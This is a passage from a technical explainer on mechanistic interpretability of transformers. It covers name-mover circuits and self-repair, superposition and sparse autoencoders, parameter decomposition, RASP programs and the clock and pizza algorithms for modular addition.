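| Negative name movers | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

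The heads were found by working backwards from the logits with path patching, which is activation patching along only the direct paths from a head to a chosen target, such as the logits or a later head's queries. The replacement sentences used three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the answer.

Three heads directly raised the logit difference, and on average they gave the indirect object 59% of their attention. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream at a name by each head's W_OV and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

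Four S-inhibition heads changed the name movers' queries. They passed on the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position had the larger effect. Wang and colleagues then gave the duplicate-token and induction heads' outputs a false position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of that patching. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore mostly pass on a pointer to a location, so the induction heads are used here for something other than predicting the next token.

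Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, so a high score on this test does not show that a circuit includes every part that matters.

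A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compare the results. The results were close for random sets and whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found one that produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. They also left the feed-forward layers running throughout. The model could still do the task with any one of these layers removed, except the first, but not with all the later ones removed together.

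The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should make it err more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary in the middle, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An added sentence about John had no such effect. This supports the role of repetition, although Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. A different set of prompts or a different search method might also have produced a different circuit.

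### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers, and the others attended to both names or copied the subject. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so would favor networks with backup heads.

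McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the attention layer's direct effect and the later compensation accounted for 92% of the variance.

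*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extends the study of self-repair from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to a million tokens of general text. Rushing and Nanda compared each head's direct effect on the right token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They therefore reject any general rule such as "70% of a late head's effect comes back".

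Part of this comes from normalisation, which usually enlarges the remaining contributions, as it did in the tiny model. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. This compensation doesn't require any other part of the model to take over the head's function.

Later parts of the model that normally oppose the head also reduce the effect of removing it. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes the subtraction too, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of one head's lost effect in over 40% of the cases where that effect was largest. The neurons that did this depended on the text.

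*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. This mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's impact. It also accounts for 39% of self-repair in a narrow task. Removing an overconfident copying head leaves less to suppress, so the reduced suppression partly offsets the removal.

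True backup heads may exist as well, but the name "backup" could be misleading. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copy names on general text even when no part of the model had been removed. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same unfinished task, and that the first to act writes a signal that stops the others. They also note evidence against this as a general account. For example, induction and previous-token heads did not appear to be self-repaired, although Rushing and Nanda had not tested this systematically.

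Self-repair makes it risky to judge a head by removing it, because the resulting change in performance can differ greatly from what the head contributes in the intact model. In the indirect-object task, removing the name movers would suggest that they hardly matter. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair when the goal is to find circuits, because a few components have such large effects that even a serious underestimate seldom hides them. This is reasonable for general text, but the name movers show that it can fail on a narrow task. Path patching and holding the normalisation scale fixed both help, but neither gives a single "true" measure of a head's importance.

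### One function over several heads, and several functions in one

The name movers also show that several heads can share a function. Conversely, a single head can perform several functions. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was already known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, the head also linked the fragments of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776 (split into "1" and "776"). Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours.

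An attention head can copy several kinds of information without mixing them up, because W_OV can write in many directions that later layers can distinguish. A neuron writes in only one direction, so a later layer needs other neurons to determine which of that neuron's meanings applies.

It is less clear whether some functions can be understood only by looking at several heads together, because no single head does anything recognisable. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model. Several methods already look for such functions by learning new units that can combine heads. But each unit usually writes in a single direction, so a general operation such as copying any token is split across many units, which may hide that it is one operation.

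### Why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, approached this through the score before the softmax. They first used a trained dictionary of feature directions to split each stream vector into a sum of features. If a_f is the strength of feature f at the query position, b_g is the strength of feature g at the key position, and v_f and v_g are their directions, then

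s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (v_fᵀ W_QK v_g) / √d + remaining terms

Each term in the double sum is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The remaining terms cover biases and whatever the dictionary does not capture.

Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The relevant heads favoured names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name in the keys of these heads, the model predicted other typical aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads, but fewer than half as many were enough if they froze the attention patterns of the rest, which suggests that other heads were compensating.

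Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found no clear sign that it first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the statement. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

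The method explains individual attention scores, but attention weights depend on how each score compares with the others. A head may attend to one word mainly because every other word scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features responsible for that.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of terms. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits queries and keys into an average and a token-specific part, which gives four terms. One term shows which tokens attract a head whatever the query, and another shows which particular pairs of tokens attract each other. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of the model write into a token and that cause a later head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive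 Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces in which queries and keys match, for example on a semantic category. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further to make its attention sparser, which leaves fewer connections to explain. The explanations then apply to the altered model, as with the models whose normalisation researchers removed.

The token at a position may not explain why a head attends there. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". This head tends to link places that do not belong together, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They also wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of these, the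 head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. In ordinary text, though, many of the head's attention patterns did not clearly fit this description.

Explaining single cases is also easier than stating a general rule. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules based on one feature at each token, but acknowledges that an attention score may depend on the balance of many feature pairs. The features that most affect where a head attends may also differ from those that most affect what it writes. For the head that links the two halves of a year, the feature pairs in each example suggested a rule covering 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

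## Feed-forward layers and features that share neurons

Once attention has brought information to a position, the feed-forward layer transforms it there. The layer's formula, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, equals a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP(h) = Σ_i σ(k_i · h + b_i) v_i + b₂

Here h is the normalised stream vector, k_i is row i of W₁, b_i is entry i of b₁ and v_i is column i of W₂. Neuron i measures how well the stream matches k_i and adds v_i in proportion to the result. The neuron in the tiny model received 1 from the head, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. If the neuron's output weights are (0, 0, −1, 0) and the biases are zero, it adds the vector that lowered the logit for "Rome".

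Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that k_i works like a key in a memory and v_i like the value stored under it. The formula resembles attention, but these keys and values are parameters, so they are the same for every text. There is also no softmax to make the neurons' activations sum to one, so many neurons can be active at once. In the gated layers of models such as Llama 3, each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies their results, so its key is a pair of vectors. When the product is negative, the neuron subtracts its value.

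### What the keys and values contain

Geva and colleagues took ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and found the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. Annotators recognised at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. Passages for lower-layer neurons often ended in the same word, while those for upper-layer neurons more often shared a topic, such as television programmes.

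The researchers read each value by multiplying it by the unembedding, much as the logit lens does with the whole stream. In the lower layers, the token that a value raised most almost never matched the word that followed the text that best activated its key. In the upper layers, the match rate rose as high as about 3.5%, which is low but far above chance. In a follow-up on GPT-2 and a similar model, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that the tokens a value raises most strongly often share a concept. They also reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by turning up ten hand-picked values. This is causal evidence that the values affect the output in roughly the way their top tokens suggest.

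The comparison with a memory is looser than it sounds. A lookup normally returns one entry, but a typical text activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and the token favoured by the layer as a whole was usually not the favourite of any single one of them. The annotators also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a key seldom stands for one thing. (Whether such entries store facts is a separate question.)

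### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons with several unrelated meanings, like the one for cat faces and car fronts, are common, although there was a good reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron activations would change what the layer computes, whereas the residual stream has no such preferred axes in theory. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar findings for artificial and biological networks, and notes that Hinton had argued as early as 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with its units.

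Many researchers therefore adopted the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, each feature is a direction in activation space, its strength is the length of the activation along that direction, and an activation is the sum of its active features. A feature can then spread over many neurons and share each of them with many other features.

This alone doesn't explain why a network would mix features when it could give each one its own neuron. The superposition hypothesis says that it has too few neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. The simplest case to work through by hand has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

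w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores a set of features as the sum of their directions and reads feature i by taking the dot product of that sum with w_i. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU both features have half their true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. A weak feature can also be lost when a strong one is active. With strengths of 1 and 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the ReLU sets the second feature to 0.

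Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give two features an axis each and drop the third. Suppose that the features are equally important, always have strength 1 when active, and occur independently with probability p. If the network reads a dropped feature as 0, dropping it causes an average squared error of p. Sharing the plane causes an error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages to 1.5p² + 1.5p³:

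| Chance that each feature is active | Error if one is dropped | Error if all three share the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

Sharing is far better when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time, and slightly worse when they are common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw the same dependence in trained networks. A network with two dimensions and five features of differing importance kept only the two most important features when all were common, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were rare. Most properties of text are rare (few sentences are about the Colosseum, for example), so the explanation is plausible for language models. But it comes from networks whose features the researchers chose themselves, and nobody has a list of the features in a real model.

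### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover that list from recorded activations. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of research on sparse coding, which describes each signal as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The input is an activation vector x, for example the residual stream at one position. The autoencoder computes

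f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where f has many more entries than x. Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

over a large number of activations, usually with the columns of W_d held at length 1. The squared term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second term, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features at once. (Some newer versions simply keep the largest entries of f and set the rest to zero.) The result is a dictionary. Each column of W_d is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of f gives its strength in a particular text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry most and try to name it. By mid-2024, they had done this for models with billions of parameters.

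In the plane example, this can go wrong even when the hypothesis is true. When the first two features are active together, the stored vector is w₁ + w₂ = (1/2, √3/2), which has length 1 and points directly away from w₃. An autoencoder with a fourth dictionary entry in that direction can describe the state with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the penalty from 2λ to λ. It would therefore tend to learn a feature for "1 and 2 together" that the network does not have. The encoder is also limited, because no single row of W_e with a bias can give feature 1 a strength of 1 whenever it is active, alone or with one other feature, and 0 otherwise.

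### What is left over, and what appears from nowhere

Real autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained. One way to measure this error is to replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and find the earlier point in training when the original model had the same loss. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4. By their measure, the altered model performed like one that had received 10% of the training computation. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so this doesn't mean the model lost 90% of its knowledge. The penalty is still large, given that only one layer's activations were replaced, and with a reconstruction meant to describe them.

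A larger dictionary reduces the error, but it also tends to split features. Several narrow entries, each for a particular context, may replace one broad entry for a topic. At the extreme, the dictionary could have one entry for every text in the training data, which would eliminate the error without explaining how the model works. No dictionary size is an obvious stopping point, so the number of features an autoencoder finds depends partly on how many its designers allow.

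Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on transformers with random parameters and scored the resulting features with an automated test, in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts where it will be active. The scores were similar to those for features from trained transformers. A likely reason is that text itself has structure, and even a random network preserves some of it. For example, a feature that is active on one particular word is easy to describe in either kind of network.

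The features of trained models could still be meaningful. They may be more abstract than those of random models, and a score for ease of description would not measure that. But a feature being easy to describe is weak evidence that the model computes anything with it.

### Features that are not single directions

The autoencoder also assumes that every feature is a direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found exceptions in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In a suitable plane of activation space, the days of the week lie in order on a circle, and so do the months. The circle makes arithmetic with days easy, because moving two days ahead is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. When the researchers changed a day's position on the circle in Mistral and Llama, the models' answers to questions such as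 "two days from Monday" tended to change accordingly.

An autoencoder could represent the circle with seven directions, one for each day. It would reconstruct the activations well, but its dictionary would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and this ordering makes the circle useful for the calculation. The circle is still consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which features may occupy small subspaces as well as single directions, because it lies in a plane and the model adds it to everything else in the stream.

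Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text through a single state vector, to repeat sequences of tokens. Small networks stored the tokens at different scales, so that the size of a token's vector, rather than its direction, marked its place in the sequence. No fixed subspace held the third token, for example, so this code violates the weaker hypothesis as well. Larger recurrent networks did use separate subspaces. The finding rules out the claim that neural networks must represent features linearly, but it does not show that transformers store anything by magnitude, or how often language models depart from linear representation.

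### Decomposing the parameters instead

All these problems come from describing activations with a dictionary that is not part of the model. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the model's parameters instead, aiming for components that add up to the original parameters, with only a few that matter for any one input. Researchers would then be explaining parts of the model itself, whatever shape the represented features have.

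Their first version was hard to use. Every component was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to specify in advance how many would be active at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures the input along v_c and writes the result along u_c. Splitting W₁ by neuron already gives pieces of this kind, since each row reads one direction of the stream and writes to one neuron. The new method searches for a better decomposition, using more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns if necessary.

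For each input, a second network estimates how much each piece is needed, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. The pieces must still reproduce the model's output, and a penalty pushes every g towards 0. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on, which should not change the output.

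The last condition guards against splitting. Suppose a decomposition has one piece for every training text, each built to give the right output for that text alone. It would pass a test that only switched off all the other pieces together, but when some of the unneeded pieces stay on at random, they spoil the output. Similarly, if two pieces cancel each other, they can be removed safely only together, so the method counts both as needed.

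This version recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one with superposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied its successor to a small language model, decomposing all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. In addition to random settings of the unneeded pieces, training used an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging setting. Of 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position.

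The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all pieces switched on and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the needed ones, depending on the cut-off. By the training-computation measure, that range amounts to 8–12%. This is close to the GPT-4 figure, but here the pieces replace every matrix in the layers at once. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ so much in size.

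The evidence on splitting is better. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one above. For transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. The decomposition also had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no clear advantage when the objectives were matched.

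### Six pieces or 150

One example from Bushnaq and colleagues bears on whether a model follows a short algorithm. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and found six, which form two pathways. One carries information about gender from "princess" to the next position through attention in layer 3. The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. The six pieces alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model.

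The six pieces can produce the word, but they do not suppress other parts of the model that make different words more likely. When an adversary chose how far to switch the other pieces back on, the word's probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The researchers did not try to understand all 150. They suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same flaw, because it does not test circuits against an adversary.

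The adversary looks for combinations of half-disabled parts that no ordinary forward pass contains. A circuit that fails its test might therefore still describe what the model normally does, so it is debatable how much weight the test deserves. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but they have no settled view on how much is enough. Their own decomposition withstands a weak adversary reasonably well but not a strong one. With 20 steps of optimisation, the altered output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence between predictions, and with 320 steps it differed by 40. The six pieces also pass a milder test, in which "her" had a probability of 0.969 when the other pieces were switched back on at random strengths. But the full model gives "her" a probability of only 0.586, so the six pieces leave out something that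 lowers the probability in an ordinary forward pass.

The pieces also help explain functions that several attention heads share. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece together make the model attend to recent tokens. Both span several heads, and removing their interaction destroyed this attention in every head that had clearly shown it. One of these heads looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but studying it alone would miss part of the operation.

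As a further test, the researchers edited the model by hand. They found a piece that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction to the one for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. But one piece in the "princess" pathway responds to both women's names and various scientific contexts, so decomposing parameters does not guarantee that each part has a single meaning.

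### Larger models, and what they give up

Four layers are very few, and other researchers have had trouble applying the method to deeper models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried it on one matrix in each of three models. They measured readability with an intruder test, in which a language model is given four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The method's pieces scored 37% on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3-8B.

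Their alternative trains a sparse autoencoder and a decomposition together. Each piece is active exactly when its matching autoencoder feature is active, and the pieces must reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is a more direct training signal than the whole model's output. The scores were 68%, 62% and 57%. On Qwen3-8B, removing the pieces tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, where selectivity means the change in that feature relative to the change in others.

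Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and returned to the indirect-object circuit. In one S-inhibition head, deleting a single pair of query and key pieces largely removed the attention to the repeated name. An induction head contained a piece for "the token after a name", but the known algorithm would need one for "the token after John", so the decomposition may still be too coarse in places.

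These results are encouraging about scale, but the method loses much of what distinguished parameter decomposition from other approaches. It no longer requires that unused pieces be removable in any combination, a requirement whose effects Cao and colleagues found to be mixed or harmful. And because autoencoder features determine when each piece is active, problems with those features can affect the pieces too. The results from deleting pieces deserve more weight than the intruder test, which measures readability, because experiments on random transformers have shown that readability is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

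Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix as the product of two matrices of mostly zeros, without training a separate network. Each unit then reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. On single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, this needed less than 1% of the data that trained alternatives used to reach the same loss. Their circuits for tasks such as indirect-object identification also had fewer connections. They too had difficulty with the 2026 method, which did not reach a comparable loss on a GPT-2 matrix. Both groups were testing a competing method on single matrices, but their agreement makes the difficulty harder to dismiss.

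Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated. The loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained at equal sparsity from the start, but the units then belong partly to a retrained model rather than the original. Counting connections also has a drawback in the residual stream, where the coordinate axes have little special meaning. A unit that writes along one simple direction can touch thousands of coordinates, but only one after a rotation.

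Some units had recognisable roles. In a circuit for comparing years, four of the six highest-ranked units that Yan and colleagues examined were associated with numbers, quantities or measurements. But units in the first feed-forward matrix often affected one another through the nonlinear function that follows it, so their joint effect was not the sum of their separate effects. Splitting a matrix into simple pieces does not by itself simplify what the layer computes, because the layer applies the nonlinear function σ between the linear maps W₁ and W₂.

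## Which programs a transformer can run, and which have been read out of trained ones

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language built from the operations of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Researchers can use RASP to study what a whole transformer can compute, rather than studying one head or layer at a time. It is harder to determine whether trained transformers actually run such programs.

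### Writing a program for a transformer

A RASP program handles all positions of a text at once. It starts with two sequences, the tokens and their position numbers (the indices). An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, as a feed-forward layer does. To move information between positions, `select` compares every position with every other one and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head, with `select` matching its query-key circuit and `aggregate` its output-value circuit.

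This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line lets each position read from itself and everything before it, and the third averages the first line's values over those positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A transformer needs one feed-forward layer followed by one attention head to do this.

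Weiss and colleagues also wrote programs that sort a sequence, count how often each token occurs, and check whether brackets are correctly nested. The bracket program showed that a transformer with a fixed number of heads and layers can do this check for any number of bracket types.

RASP simplifies real transformers. An elementwise operation can be any function, however wide a feed-forward layer would have to be to compute it, so a short program may still need a large transformer. A head attends equally to every position it selects. The original language also lets a position read from later ones, which GPT-style models do not allow.

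*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into the parameters of a GPT-style transformer without normalisation. It first works out which values each variable in the program can take. It then builds a feed-forward block for each elementwise operation, often a lookup table, and an attention head for each pair of `select` and `aggregate`. Finally, it assigns these parts to layers and gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. For the program above, the stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac`.

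Transformers compiled with Tracr come with source code, so an explanation of one can be checked against it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a second network to recover the RASP code from the compiled parameters. It reproduced the code exactly for more than 30% of the test programs, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote were functionally equivalent to the originals. But Tracr's output is an unusually easy case, because no two variables share a direction. When Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models into a smaller residual stream, the models dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones in superposition, which is closer to what researchers expect of trained networks.

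### What a single forward pass cannot do

Every text goes through the same layers once, so a forward pass cannot keep repeating a step until some condition holds. RASP has no loops of this kind either. A transformer can imitate a loop by using one layer per repetition, but the number of layers limits how many times it can repeat.

Suppose a text lists a thousand people, each of whom points to one other person, and asks who is 500 links from Anna. Following one link per layer would take 500 layers. It is faster for every position to update its link in each round so that it points to whoever its current target points to. This doubles the distance each link spans, so ten rounds cover 1,024 links. The number of steps in the obvious algorithm can therefore overstate the depth a model needs. But a model that uses this faster method with a fixed number of layers will still fail once the chain is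 long enough.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general limit in 2023. They assumed that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to store a position. They showed that circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, can simulate any such transformer. The circuits' depth stays fixed as the text grows, and their size grows at most polynomially. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, which includes addition, multiplication and sorting. Most complexity theorists think that TC⁰ excludes following arbitrarily long chains of links and evaluating arbitrarily nested logical formulas, but nobody has proved this.

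The theorem gives an upper limit, so a problem inside the class may still be beyond any transformer that training would find. It also concerns texts of unlimited length, so it does not rule out that a large model can solve every chain that fits in its context window.

C-RASP is a narrower language that may come closer to what transformers learn. Its programs count the positions so far that meet a condition and compare weighted sums of these counts. To check that brackets of one type are balanced, for example, a program tests that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is never negative and ends at zero. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that C-RASP can express strictly less than FO(M), a logic with majority votes that Merrill and Sabharwal showed can express log-precision transformers.

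Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, relaxes the limit on depth. Each new token triggers another forward pass that can read all the earlier tokens, so the model can name one person per link and follow the chain for as long as it keeps writing. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on the number of steps. A number that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. With a number proportional to the length, a transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. (The last two results assume slight changes to normalisation.)

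The last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a written token. Later positions can attend to vectors from earlier positions, but each layer can use only the vectors that lower layers produced. Any serial steps beyond those in a single forward pass therefore go through the text.

### Programs that exist and programs that training finds

A RASP program for a task shows that some setting of a transformer's parameters solves it, but not that training will find that setting. Weiss and colleagues took eight tasks, worked out how many layers and heads each program needed, and trained transformers of that size. Most reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting tokens after a start marker. Some others, such as reversing a sequence, matched in part.

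Sorting was the clearest exception. The RASP program counts how many tokens are smaller than a given one, then moves the token to that position, which takes two layers. Trained transformers with one layer did just as well. Their attention was nearly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues think they counted how often each letter occurred and worked out the sorted sequence from the counts, which works because the alphabet is small. When the researchers added a penalty for attention that differed from the program's, the models did learn the program's attention patterns and still scored over 99%.

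Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. Parity, the problem of determining whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, is in TC⁰, and Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer for it by hand in 2022. The best parity model that Huang and colleagues trained was 93.9% accurate on strings of the length it had trained on, but only 63.2% accurate on strings two to three times as long, compared with about 50% for guessing.

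### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out its algorithm from the parameters and activations. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Attention and the feed-forward layer multiply the coordinates of two such points and combine the products:

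cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

This gives the point for the sum. The unembedding then assigns each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

With only one circle, neighbouring answers would get almost the same score. For k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different values of k. A wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another.

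Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies the algorithm relies on, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. This is one of the best examples of a short algorithm found in a network that nobody designed to contain it, although the network has only one layer and performs only this task.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can solve the task differently. They called the first method the clock and the second the pizza. A pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average is

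cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. The feed-forward layer still has to double this angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value.

On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The clock method adds the angles to get 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3. The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two points, at 225 degrees, and doubles that angle, which also gives 450. But the midpoint is only 0.26 of the way from the centre to the rim, so the signal is weak. For 10 + 4, the two points are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre, which contains no information about the sum. Other circles have to make up for this, since each has a different frequency and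 so places different pairs of numbers opposite each other.

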